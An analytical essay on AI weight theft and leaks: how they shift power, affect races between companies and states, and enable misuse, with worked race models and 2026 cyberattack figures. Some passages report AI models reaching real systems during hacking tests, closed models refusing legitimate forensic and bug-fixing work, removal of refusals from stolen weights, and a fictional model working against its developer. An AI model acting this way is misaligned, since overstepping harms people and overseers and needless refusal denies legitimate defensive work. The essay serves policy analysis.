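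A leaked model would not replace the power citizens lose through automation. 80,000 Hours argues that once AI does all the economic and military work, people have no valuable labour to withhold and no force to threaten, so strikes and uprisings stop working. Rebels might use the leaked model to attack the regime's automated weapons, but the regime could run many more copies to look for the same flaws. A leak would therefore help citizens most while the government still depended on them and they could still rent chips to run the model.

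### One state over others

Private theft is a more plausible check on a state that tries to dominate other countries, because the most likely thief is a rival government, which has an army and may have enough chips to use the copied weights.

In a 2024 chapter of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner used the Gulf War to show how much a modest technological lead can matter. The American-led coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi ones, mainly because it had better sensors, guided weapons and aircraft. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. He was arguing that the United States and its allies must stay ahead, but the same reasoning gives their rivals a motive for theft. A country two years behind might avoid Iraq's position if theft cut the gap to a few months.

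Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers a more extreme outcome. By default, whoever governs the first project to build AGI would control how its systems behave and what they build next. If AI then improved itself fast enough, the project might automate nearly the whole economy, quickly raise an army, disarm every other military power and prevent anyone else from building comparable AI, which would make it in effect a world government. It might choose to hand power back, for instance by publishing its models, but nothing would oblige it to.

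Forethought presents this as unfinished work. Its argument depends on progress being fast, long-lasting and confined to one project. Forethought also describes a world where bottlenecks slow AI down, competitors soon catch up and existing governments cope. It does not expect a private company to rule the world, because the company's government could take it over by force. A government's project would be harder to stop from inside the country, so any check would have to come from abroad.

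Other countries could keep the balance by threatening to go to war, or to withhold parts the leader needs to make chips, unless the leader gave them the weights. Forethought also expects that countries outside the project might steal the weights, neglect safety or launch a military attack to avoid being dominated. It wants to make such actions less tempting by giving those countries a large share of the benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty.

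If a leader hands over weights under threat, it knows that its rival has them. A secret theft leaves the leader unaware of the rival's copy, so the copy cannot deter it unless the thief demonstrates some of its new abilities. The thief could still hide where those abilities came from.

Theft could do most to restore the balance when AI progress is neither very slow nor very fast. If progress is slow, a rival with good models of its own is only months behind, and the theft changes little. If it is very fast, the stolen copy may be out of date before the thief can run it. Zuckerberg worries in his essay that a self-improving AI might learn to get a hundred times as much intelligence from each gigawatt. A system running on a fraction of the world's compute could then outmatch everyone else combined, and a rival that had stolen the weights before that improvement would still be far behind.

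A public leak would give the model to many governments at once, including democracies that fear domination by either the United States or China. They could run it in their own countries, and nobody could cut off their access. But the United States and China have about four fifths of the world's AI compute, so most other governments could run relatively few copies. The leak would also help authoritarian governments that lacked the skill to steal the model themselves.

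### What the thief does at home

The states most often named as likely thieves are authoritarian, so a theft that protects one of them from foreign domination could also strengthen its control over its own people. Amodei described this danger in a reply to the open letter, published on Anthropic's website on 27 July 2026. He feared that authoritarian governments would use powerful AI to gain permanent military superiority and for "incredibly deep repression of their own people". He wrote that this concern did not depend on whether they published the weights, and that the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret and gave only to its army, for drones, and to its Ministry of State Security, for surveillance.

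Amodei was writing about models that such governments build themselves, but a stolen American model could serve the same purposes. The theft might then prevent one government from dominating the world while helping another make its rule at home permanent.

A single theft may add less to repression than this suggests. China already has capable models of its own, and a government that wants to read millions of messages probably needs cheap models more than it needs the best one. China's own models also reduce the benefit of the theft, because a country with good models is already harder to dominate.

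Anthropic has a commercial interest in this dispute, since it sells access to closed models and competes with the Chinese companies that Amodei wants to restrain. Axios reports that critics, including White House AI adviser David Sacks, accused it of using safety concerns to defend its business. Amodei denied this and opposed banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, admitting that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition. But he supports policies that would also hold back some of Anthropic's rivals, including tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

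Zuckerberg has different commercial interests and defends both distillation and open models, but he also supports export controls on chips, which he says have slowed foreign developers. Their agreement is some evidence that the concern about China is more than a sales argument for closed models, though it does not show how much a stolen copy would increase repression.

### Two holders or many

A second holder could prevent the most complete form of entrenchment. 80,000 Hours points out that a regime that ruled the whole world would face no external threat. A rival state with a comparable model would pose such a threat, even if neither government could be removed from within.

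But two countries that hold the same model may still cooperate on some things. Both would want to stop a third country from getting it, just as the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. For people in the rest of the world, two dominant powers might be only a modest improvement on one. Citizens of the two countries might notice no difference in how much say they had over their own government.

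Even if a thief keeps a stolen model private, some of its capabilities could reach the public indirectly. The thief's government might let its companies distil the model and publish the results, giving the public an imitation without revealing where it came from. Amodei notes that many of the Chinese companies that distil American models release open weights. But a government that valued the stolen model for its army or police would have good reason to forbid its companies from distilling and publishing it.

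Theft therefore tends to turn one holder into two when the thief keeps the weights private. It spreads power to the public only if someone publishes the weights and enough people outside the two governments have the chips to run them.

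## Effects on races between companies and states

Companies and governments know that someone may steal their models, and this can change how fast they build them. If the loser of a race can copy the winner's model, winning is worth less and both sides have less reason to hurry. But a theft during a race also erases the lead that the front-runner could have used to make its systems safe. Formal models of AI races help compare these two effects, although hardly any include theft.

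### Why the prospect of theft could slow a race

Jordan argues that better security gives countries more reason to race, because it makes winning more valuable and losing more frightening. Another short post on the same forum makes the same argument but calls the effect plausible rather than likely.

Suppose winning is worth 100 to a country and losing is worth −50. If the loser steals the winner's model, both end up with 20. When theft succeeds with probability q, the average values of winning and losing are as follows.

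- Winning is worth 100 − 80q.
- Losing is worth −50 + 70q.
- The difference between them, which is what the countries are racing for, is (1 − q) × 150.

If theft is impossible, the stakes, meaning the difference in value between winning and losing, are 150. If theft succeeds 60% of the time, winning is worth 52 and losing is worth −8, so the stakes fall to 60. Suppose a crash programme would raise a country's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, but its expense and added danger would together reduce the country's payoff by 20. If theft is impossible, the programme brings a benefit of 30, so the country goes ahead. If theft succeeds 60% of the time, the benefit is only 12, and the country does better without the programme.

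The stakes would fall just as much if the theft left both countries with −20 instead of 20, because only the difference between winning and losing matters. The example assumes, however, that each country can steal from the other. If only China could steal, the stakes at q = 0.6 would be 102 for the United States and 108 for China, so the incentive to race would fall by only about 30%, compared with 60% when both countries can steal. American intelligence agencies are also very capable, so theft in both directions is possible.

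Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing does not serve a country's own interests, partly because rivals can steal its models. People who favour a race expect the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a large enough lead to dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single step in capability would provide this. A country might need to be many steps ahead, and it would struggle to get that far while rivals can steal each new model. Racing would then bring all the usual dangers with less benefit.

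Losing the race may also harm a nuclear power less than the example assumes. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), James Fearon argues that AGI will not let a country reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons or block all its missiles, so even a country far ahead in AI could not safely invade. That would lower the stakes whether or not anyone can steal weights. But Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders believe. A government that expects losing to be fatal will race just as hard even if it is wrong.

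### Why investors pay despite weak security

If anyone could steal any model, nobody could profit from training one, and AGI would come only from a donor who wanted everyone to have it. Present security is much better than that, but Jordan thinks states could almost certainly steal from the leading companies. He also gives the main objection to his own argument, which is that if theft destroys the reward for building AGI, it is hard to explain why investors had just put $40 billion into OpenAI, whose explicit goal was to build it, when he wrote.

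One explanation is that the most likely thieves are intelligence services, which would not compete with the company for customers. A theft could therefore cancel a country's military advantage without costing the company any revenue.

Investors also need each model to earn its money quickly, with or without theft. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates that a version of a model loses market share at a rate of 2.78 log points a year when rivals keep pace with the frontier. At that rate, its share halves about every three months and falls to about 6% of its starting level after a year. A business that can survive that decline can also survive a thief who starts selling a copy some months after release.

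Some investors may believe, perhaps wrongly, that the company can keep its lead. They may expect it to improve its security before its models become decisive, or to turn a temporary advantage into lasting contracts and a larger supply of chips. Jordan wonders whether the explanation is the same as for open models, which companies pay to develop and then give away. If so, companies expect to profit from something other than exclusive possession of the weights.

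These explanations suggest that the prospect of theft does little to slow companies. It should matter more to governments, which care about military advantage and whose rivals are the likely thieves. But weak security does not seem to have discouraged them either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that in 2024 a US congressional commission proposed a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI, and that the American government's AI Action Plan called it "imperative" to win the race. The leading developers were then at about SL2 or SL3, so a capable state could probably have stolen the result. American officials may have expected security to improve in time, or may not have considered theft at all. Governments might push even harder if theft were impossible, but nobody has measured this.

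### What a leader could do with its lead

A leader that is six months ahead can stop for nearly six months to work on safety and still finish first. If a rival has a 60% chance of stealing the model and wiping out the lead, the expected lead is 0.4 × 6, or 2.4 months. But the leader will end up with either six months or none, so if it discovers a safety problem that takes four months to fix, it has a 40% chance of fixing it without falling behind. A thief with few chips would not catch up completely, so these figures overstate the loss in some cases.

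Without theft, a lead can last longer than it appears to. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up ideas from the leader. When the leader stops, the follower gradually runs out of things to learn from it and slows down. In the paper's main example, a follower six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's ideas and needs 12 months to catch up after the leader stops.

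Gan then halves the rate at which ideas spread, to represent better security over training methods. Catching up now takes 14.9 months. If the leader uses the longest pause that keeps it ahead, and does safety research throughout, the chance of a global catastrophe falls from 29% to 18%. If both sides race at full speed, it is 80%. Gan chose illustrative inputs rather than estimating them from data, so the direction of the change matters more than its size.

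The theft of weights would be more sudden than this spread of ideas. A leader that had planned a year's pause might lose the whole year overnight. But it could recover quickly, because Gan's follower does its own research at only about 13% of the leader's pace when both have equally capable models. A single theft would then prevent the pause without making the leader lose the race. To keep the leader from ever slowing down, the rival would have to steal again each time the leader pulled ahead.

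### A race in which the leader chooses its risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best-known formal version of the argument that a small lead is dangerous.

1. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1.
2. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. Teams can therefore make up for lower capability by taking more risk.
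3. The winner's level of safety is also the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise the AI causes a disaster.
4. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to every other team. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The number e, which the paper calls enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Each team may know no team's capability, only its own, or every team's. The table gives the chance of disaster in each case, calculated from the paper's formulas with μ set to 1.

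| What teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% |

More enmity between teams increases the danger in every case, and so does adding teams at this value of μ. Knowledge of capabilities also increases it, because a team that knows it is behind can see exactly how much safety it would have to give up to win. A team that knows nothing about anyone's capability has to guard against causing a disaster itself.

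When everyone's capability is known, the result depends on the lead. Suppose the leader's capability exceeds its nearest rival's by Δ, and the leader chooses safety s. The rival can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning is worth about s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The rival prefers not to compete if s is at most Δ/e, so the leader sets s to Δ/e, or to 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. Disaster is certain when there is no lead. With e at 1, a lead of 0.3 gives a 30% chance of a working AI and a 70% chance of disaster.

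*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* applies this model to spying. Espionage reduces the lead, gives rivals information about each other's progress and makes them more hostile. In the model, all three usually increase the danger. The essay concludes that people worried about AI safety have reason to oppose spying even if they don't care which side wins.

A public leak could do further damage by bringing new competitors into the race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a recent model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed. The effect would arise only if the new holders had enough chips and skill to compete at the frontier.

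### Both effects in one calculation

Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves out theft, but a small extension can cover both effects of theft. A theft during the race reduces the lead, Δ, to zero. Losing is also less bad if the loser might steal the finished AI. If that later theft succeeds with probability q and leaves the loser as well off as the winner, the effective enmity falls from e to e(1 − q).

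The table shows the average chance that the winner's AI works as intended, assuming that e is 1 and each theft has an independent 60% chance of success.

| Thefts that can happen | Lead of 0.3 | Lead of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 60% |
| Only of the finished AI | 75% | 100% |
| Only during the race | 12% | 24% |
| Both | 30% | 40% |

With the smaller lead, the two effects cancel exactly. The leader has a 60% chance of losing its lead, but if it keeps the lead, it can maintain two and a half times as much safety because its rival has much less to fear from losing. With the larger lead, theft does more harm than good, because the leader could already maintain a fair amount of safety and the fall in enmity cannot raise the chance of success above 100%.

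These assumptions make theft look more helpful than it may be. If the winner also suffers when the loser copies its AI, the winner has less to gain from a safe victory and theft helps less. The calculation also leaves out any hostility that theft causes.

Safety would benefit most if nobody could steal a model during the race but everyone expected to be able to copy the finished AI. The reverse seems at least as likely, because the winner could use its new AI to find and fix flaws in its own security. Rivals would then reduce the lead by stealing early models, but the stakes would stay high because rivals would have little hope of copying the final one.

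### When a close race is safer

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a close race can be safer than an uneven one. In its model, two states progress through three levels of knowledge about a technology. In each period a state can wait, use the most powerful version it can build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning but raises the risk of an accident that would be catastrophic for both sides, which both consider worse than losing. A state that reaches the third level can use the technology without risk.

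Suppose one state is at level 2 and the other is at level 1. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a state that uses the most powerful version it can build has an 11% chance of causing a disaster, while using a version one level lower carries a 1% chance. The state at level 1 has only the riskier option. It takes that risk if it badly wants to avoid losing and its crude technology has a fair chance of working. Once it reaches level 2, it can use technology as powerful as before with a 1% risk, so catching up makes the race safer.

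The opposite happens if the states are only moderately hostile, or if the laggard is too weak to win even by gambling. The laggard then waits until it catches up, and the danger rises when it does. As in Armstrong's model, greater enmity never reduces the risk.

The two models give different results because they rest on different assumptions about what a laggard gains by catching up. In Armstrong's model, capability brings no knowledge of safety, and a smaller lead only forces the leader to take more risks. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a state that learns more becomes more capable and better at avoiding accidents. A laggard in this model can also win from behind, so it can be dangerous before it has caught up.

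Stolen weights do not fit the second model well, because the thief becomes more capable at once but gets little of what the developer has learned about running the system safely. A rival that also stole the developer's safety research would be more like the laggard that catches up in the second model. If only the weights are stolen, Armstrong's assumption seems closer to the truth.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support for the idea that laggards take more risks. People who were behind in a simplified AI race showed a stronger tendency to choose unsafe development, and they also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Players in a game are a weak guide to how governments behave, but the result is a reason not to assume that a large lead always makes a race safer.

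Stafford and colleagues also consider a future in which great powers can no longer keep secrets from each other. Two hostile states with equal knowledge might become more careful. But openness could also make a state that was hopelessly behind strong enough to gamble, and a state that expects to lose its advantage soon might take risks to use it first. This last danger undercuts the idea that theft calms a race. A government that expects a rival to have its model in three months has less reason to hurry towards the next one, but more reason to use the present one before the rival gets it.

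### What rivals can see

In the 2013 model, each team chooses its level of safety once and cannot respond to what the others do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the risk of disaster grows as the more advanced firm moves further ahead of that research. If the risk is low, both firms race at full speed. If it is high enough, at least one firm would do better by slowing down. The leader may then move a certain distance past the safe level and wait there until safety research or its rival catches up.

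The model does not include theft, but its rules suggest what a theft would do. The risk of disaster depends only on the more advanced firm, so copying that firm's weights does not increase the risk at first. The two firms are then level, and both can wait for safety research to catch up if they are only slightly past the safe point, but both race if they are far past it. The model probably understates the danger because it leaves out the possibility that a thief handles the weights less carefully than the developer.

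Fudenberg and Koh also find that firms have more trouble holding back when they can hide their newest models for a time, because one can build up a lead before the other can respond. Spying could reduce this problem by revealing what a rival has. Knowledge of a rival's progress increases the danger in Armstrong's model but helps here, because a firm that sees its rival slow down can slow down too. Weight theft is a poor way to get this benefit because only the thief learns how capable its rival's model is. The leader may not even know that it has lost its lead.

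### Whether leaders spend their leads on safety

Losing a lead to theft makes a race more dangerous only if the leader would have used that time for safety. Suppose a leader is six months ahead but would use only one of those months for safety work. A 60% chance of theft then reduces its expected lead by 3.6 months but its expected safety work by only 0.6 months.

So far, leading AI companies have used little of their leads to slow down. Brundage writes in the collection with Kreps that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security. OpenAI's two-week pause in some training after the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in November 2026, show that companies will sometimes stop, but only for weeks.

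The heads of the leading companies say they would do more if others joined them. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he answered "I think so" (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). Amodei agreed, but said it was very hard to reach an enforceable agreement.

A country's lead over another country can also be longer than its best company's lead over domestic rivals. If the best American company is six months ahead of China but only a month ahead of another American company, it cannot stop for six months without losing business at home. If China stole its model, the company would lose time that it was not going to use anyway. The national lead becomes useful for safety only if the American companies slow down together, by agreement or because their government makes them.

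Leaders in the race may become more cautious as the danger grows, as they do in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* when the risk of disaster is high. A lead would then be most useful for safety when AI is most dangerous, which is also when rivals would most want to steal the model. Past behaviour suggests that theft does little harm to safety today, but it may be a poor guide to how much harm theft would do later.

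### Hostility and agreements

Rivals can also do many things that the race models leave out. A commenter on *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* objects that a country convinced its rival was about to build an all-powerful AI might start a war, or use nuclear weapons, instead of adjusting its research. The commenter adds that without spying, the leader in a race may not know it is ahead, so it might assume the worst about its rival and spend as little on safety as it could.

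Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that a state facing domination might turn to sabotage or missile strikes on data centres. Such an attack could be less tempting if the state can quietly copy the model instead. But the victim may discover the theft, and may be more willing to retaliate because it has just lost its advantage.

Hostility after a theft could also stop rivals from slowing down together. *Racing to Ruin* models two firms, each unsure whether its rival is rational or will never stop. When the firms have little confidence that their rival is rational, every equilibrium ends in disaster, because neither expects the other to follow if it stops. The model does not include theft, and a government might steal weights because it is rational. Still, a country whose best model has just been stolen would probably find it harder to believe that the thief would honour a pause.

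Theft could weaken an agreement to pause even if trust survived. Gan considers two countries that have agreed to pause while each watches for secret work by the other. If one country has a lead, it has some time to respond when its rival cheats. In the main example, this lets the agreement hold for almost 19 months, until the growing supply of chips makes cheating too fast to respond to. If the two countries are equal in capability and chips, whichever one cheats is ahead at once. The agreement then holds for about 12 months if the cheating country needs a 12-month lead to gain a decisive advantage, and cannot hold at all if six months is enough. A theft that made the countries' models equal would move them closer to this case of equal countries, though their chip supplies could still differ.

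The scenario *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, illustrates how these reactions might combine. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of a model that a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses to speed up its research. The company notices and tells the White House. The president authorises cyberattacks on the leading Chinese developer, but they do little damage, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan. Months later OpenBrain finds signs that a newer model is working against it. Those who want to continue argue that China is close behind. In one of the two endings the company continues and AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the other, the company slows down.

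The scenario shows that one theft could reduce the lead and increase hostility at the same time, but its events are invented, so it is not evidence that a real theft would have these effects. Under the incentive argument, officials who expected theft to continue would lose interest in the race, but the government in the story responds by guarding the weights more closely.

### Deterrence by sabotage

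*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, proposes using the threat of attack to prevent a race. It calls the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, and a state that expected this would have little reason to try. The rivals might begin by secretly corrupting a training run, then launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb the data centres.

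Deterrence by sabotage resembles the argument that theft discourages racing, since in both cases a country expects to lose its advantage before it can benefit from it. But because sabotage destroys the project instead of creating another copy of the model, it could discourage a race without giving dangerous AI to more countries, if it worked as a deterrent.

The main objection is that a state may not know when to act. Everyone can see a nuclear attack, but a training run that is about to produce a decisive model may look much like any other. A state could wait for proof until it is too late, or act early and start a war over an ordinary model. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Kreps argues that such uncertainty about a rival's progress is the main source of danger before AGI arrives. Mueller adds that victims may struggle to identify who carried out a covert attack, which makes the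 threat of retaliation a weaker deterrent.

Theft makes the proposal harder to carry out. Once a rival has copied the weights, destroying the data centre that trained them does not remove the copy, which may be running at a secret site. Better security causes a different problem. A developer that can stop the best foreign hackers from stealing its weights can probably also stop them from corrupting its training runs or learning how far it has got. Its rivals would then have to choose between accepting its lead and openly attacking its data centres.

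## Effects on misuse by criminals and reckless actors

Besides the few rich companies and states racing to build the best AI, stolen or leaked weights could reach criminals, terrorists and careless developers, who need far fewer chips to do harm than a rival needs to compete. Jordan's argument for weak security leaves out this danger.

### What changes when a model leaves its developer

A criminal who uses a model through its developer's service can sometimes get around the safeguards, for example by opening a new account after a ban. But each attempt takes time and shows the developer what to block next. Someone who holds the weights can remove the model's refusals and run it where nobody else can monitor it or switch it off.

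Outsiders also learn less about crimes committed with a leaked model. In *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic can see misuse only of its own models, and that sophisticated attackers may choose open-source ones to avoid being watched. Attackers who do this now usually have to accept a weaker model, but a leaked frontier model would remove that disadvantage.

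A leaked closed model could be more dangerous than an open-weight model of the same general ability. A developer that plans to publish its weights can leave dangerous virology papers out of the training data. The 2025 essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* guesses that such measures might cut the risk of bioterrorism to a half or a third. A developer that expects to keep the model on its own servers has less reason to do this, because it can filter the model's answers instead. If the weights leak, whoever obtains them can draw on the dangerous knowledge without those filters.

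Careless holders of stolen or leaked weights can cause harm unintentionally by losing control of the model, as developers have during tests. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that during the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems while their developers were testing their hacking skills. In most cases, the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details.

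### The arithmetic of many holders

Suppose n people or organisations hold a dangerous model, and each has a probability p of causing a catastrophe with it in a given year, whatever the others do. The chance that none of them causes one is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Number of holders | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
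| 3 | 3% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 63% |

Three holders of a model's weights who each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe pose about the same total risk as 300 holders who each have a 0.01% chance. A model that thousands of people can run is therefore safe only if almost all of them are extremely unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, 2016) describes a related problem in which any one of several well-meaning people can take an action that affects everyone, such as publishing research on a dangerous virus. Each person judges, with some error, whether the action would do more good than harm. If everyone acts on their own judgment, the action happens as soon as the most optimistic person approves, even if all the others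 think it is a mistake.

For example, suppose the true value of an action is −1, and each person's estimate differs from it by a random error with a standard deviation of 1. One person has a 16% chance of wrongly judging the action to be worthwhile. With five people, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 58%, and with ten it is 82%. Connecting a powerful model to the internet and letting it work unsupervised could be an action of this kind. So could leaking the weights, if many employees have access to them and each must decide whether the public should have the model.

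Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this position should give weight to what the others think, for instance by acting only if a majority agrees. The developers of frontier models could in principle consult each other this way, but a thief who wants to keep a copy secret cannot, and the thousands of people who download a leaked model have no practical way to.

Both calculations assume that the holders are independent, but they aren't. People who rely on the same mistaken evidence tend to make the same mistake, so each additional person adds less risk than the curse suggests. Uncertainty about p has a similar effect. If p is equally likely to be zero or 2%, its average is still 1%, but the chance of at least one catastrophe among a hundred holders falls from 63% to 43%. With three holders, the chance stays at about 3%.

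One attack can also change the chance of the next. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* warns that a widely reported case of AI-assisted bioterrorism could inspire imitators, as mass shootings have in the United States. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog post from August 2026, expects an attack to make later ones less likely overall, because governments overreact to disasters that have already happened. It predicts that AI will make terrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and that a government would ban open models after the first few deaths. A ban could stop developers from publishing more models, but it would do much less to contain one that had already leaked. The post concedes that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no small attack to serve as a warning.

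Holders might also restrain one another, as the protective argument assumes, which would reduce p as n grows. But if p is 1% with three holders, it would have to fall to about 0.03% with a hundred for the overall danger to be no greater.

### One state or everyone

A private theft usually adds one holder of the weights. If the developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a less careful state has a 3% chance, the theft raises the total risk from 1% to about 4%. If a public leak gives the same model to 10,000 people who can run it, their combined chance of causing a catastrophe is about 63%, even if each person's chance is only 0.01%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a theft that stays private is probably much less dangerous than a leak.

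State theft and public leaks are also likely to cause different kinds of harm. A government would gain little from a pandemic it could not keep from its own people, but a public leak might reach the few people who would welcome one. A state is much more likely to use a stolen model for hacking, since that may be one of its reasons for stealing it. Theft could also give a weak state abilities it could not develop on its own. One reader of *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* comments that North Korea probably can't build a frontier model from scratch, but might be able to retrain one on a large scale for weapons work.

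The difference shrinks if the state's own copy gets out, or if the state passes the model to criminal groups that work for it.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

Criminals can already download capable open-weight models and use them without a developer's safeguards. How they use these models is the best available evidence of how they would use a leaked frontier model.

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The attackers were using software that directs an AI model through the steps of a break-in, a type of tool that security teams had developed to test their own defences. The NCSC said the tools worked faster and searched more thoroughly than human attackers, and cost little to run. It attributed the low cost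 largely to the tools' wide availability, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to closed models.

The most widely used tool, Artex, was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission in October. In a notice on 5 December, the FBI said that campaigns using AI had hit government, law enforcement and other critical sectors around the world since at least October (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). America's cybersecurity agency, CISA, said that week that it had responded to "numerous" such attacks. The FBI gave no total. People still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026).

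Japan has published the clearest figures. Its privacy regulator received 2,094 reports of breaches through unauthorised access between April and 16 October, compared with 1,256 in all of the previous fiscal year, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The regulator received fewer than 200 a month from April to June, and 830 in the first 16 days of October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for all of September, so the daily rate rose about fivefold from September to October.

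These figures show a sudden rise in breaches, but not how much of it AI caused. Nippon.com writes that many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but doesn't say what share. A single attack on a cloud provider can also produce reports from many of its customers. But the figures exclude financial and telecommunications firms, so the true number of breaches is higher.

No agency has published what share of attacks used open models or resold access, and none has attributed an attack to stolen frontier weights. Resold access still runs on the developer's servers, where the developer can detect it and cut it off, so only the attacks that used open models show what happens when nobody can withdraw the model.

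Artex also shows how hard it is to withdraw something that people can copy. Its developers released it openly in July, and attackers were misusing it within weeks. It disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October. By late November, a search of internet data had found 8,427 exposed Artex control panels, 7,596 of which first appeared after that date. Some of the panels belonged to researchers and security teams rather than attackers. A leaked model would probably spread in much the same way, although running one takes far more computing power than running a hacking tool.

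So far, these attacks have mostly succeeded against poorly secured targets. The NCSC said that they exploited no new kinds of weakness, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them. A leaked frontier model could threaten better-defended targets as well. An article in Lawfare describes an independent test of Kimi 2.5, an open model from January 2026. The model was competitive with the leading closed models on structured hacking tasks but worse at finding and exploiting flaws. Against an organisation that has already fixed the known flaws, an attacker most needs to find new ones. The Zero Energy tests suggest that a criminal with GPT-6.2 Astra's weights could attack networks that are out of reach with an older model.

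### Biological weapons

The evidence on biological weapons comes from tests and estimates. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. Those safeguards work only if people use the models through the companies' services.

Open models were already close to the level of closed ones. Zhang describes a test OpenAI ran before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, which covered practical knowledge for biology laboratory work, including how to work out why an experiment has failed. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. The best models came within five points of the estimated score of human experts. The test may exaggerate the danger, because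 answering such questions is easier than doing the laboratory work. But the results suggest that a leak of a closed model from that period would have added little to what terrorists could already download.

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* estimates that open models able to give amateurs significant help with biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year on average. Most of these expected deaths come from a small increase in the yearly chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which the essay says killed about 30 million people. The essay puts that increase at "somewhat more than 0.1% per year". An increase of exactly 0.1% would give an average of 30,000 deaths a year, so the 100,000 figure requires an increase of about 0.3%, or a chance of even worse pandemics. The essay calls the estimate very uncertain, mainly because nobody knows how many competent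 people want to cause a pandemic.

*Open Questions On Open Weights* expresses less concern because most bioterrorists have been ineffective. Among the attacks by non-state groups that Wikipedia lists, the median number of deaths is zero, and poisons such as ricin do not spread from person to person. This is a good reason to expect most future attacks to fail too, but the estimate of 100,000 depends on a single very rare success, and a median gives almost no information about the chance of that.

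A leak would be more dangerous if the model could do more than help amateurs repeat known work. A model that sped up research into new biological weapons could make the worst possible pandemic worse, and it would help trained scientists as well as novices.

### Whether defenders need the weights too

Supporters of wide access reply that network defenders need capable models as much as attackers do. Their best example is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The company described it in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. The intruder began with a malicious dataset, stole login details and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. The company then had a log of more than 17,000 events to analyse.

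Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with leading closed models. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers, so the stolen login details in the log never left its systems. The work took hours instead of the usual days. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, cited the incident when he argued against limiting American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without difficulty. He added that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused to work on.

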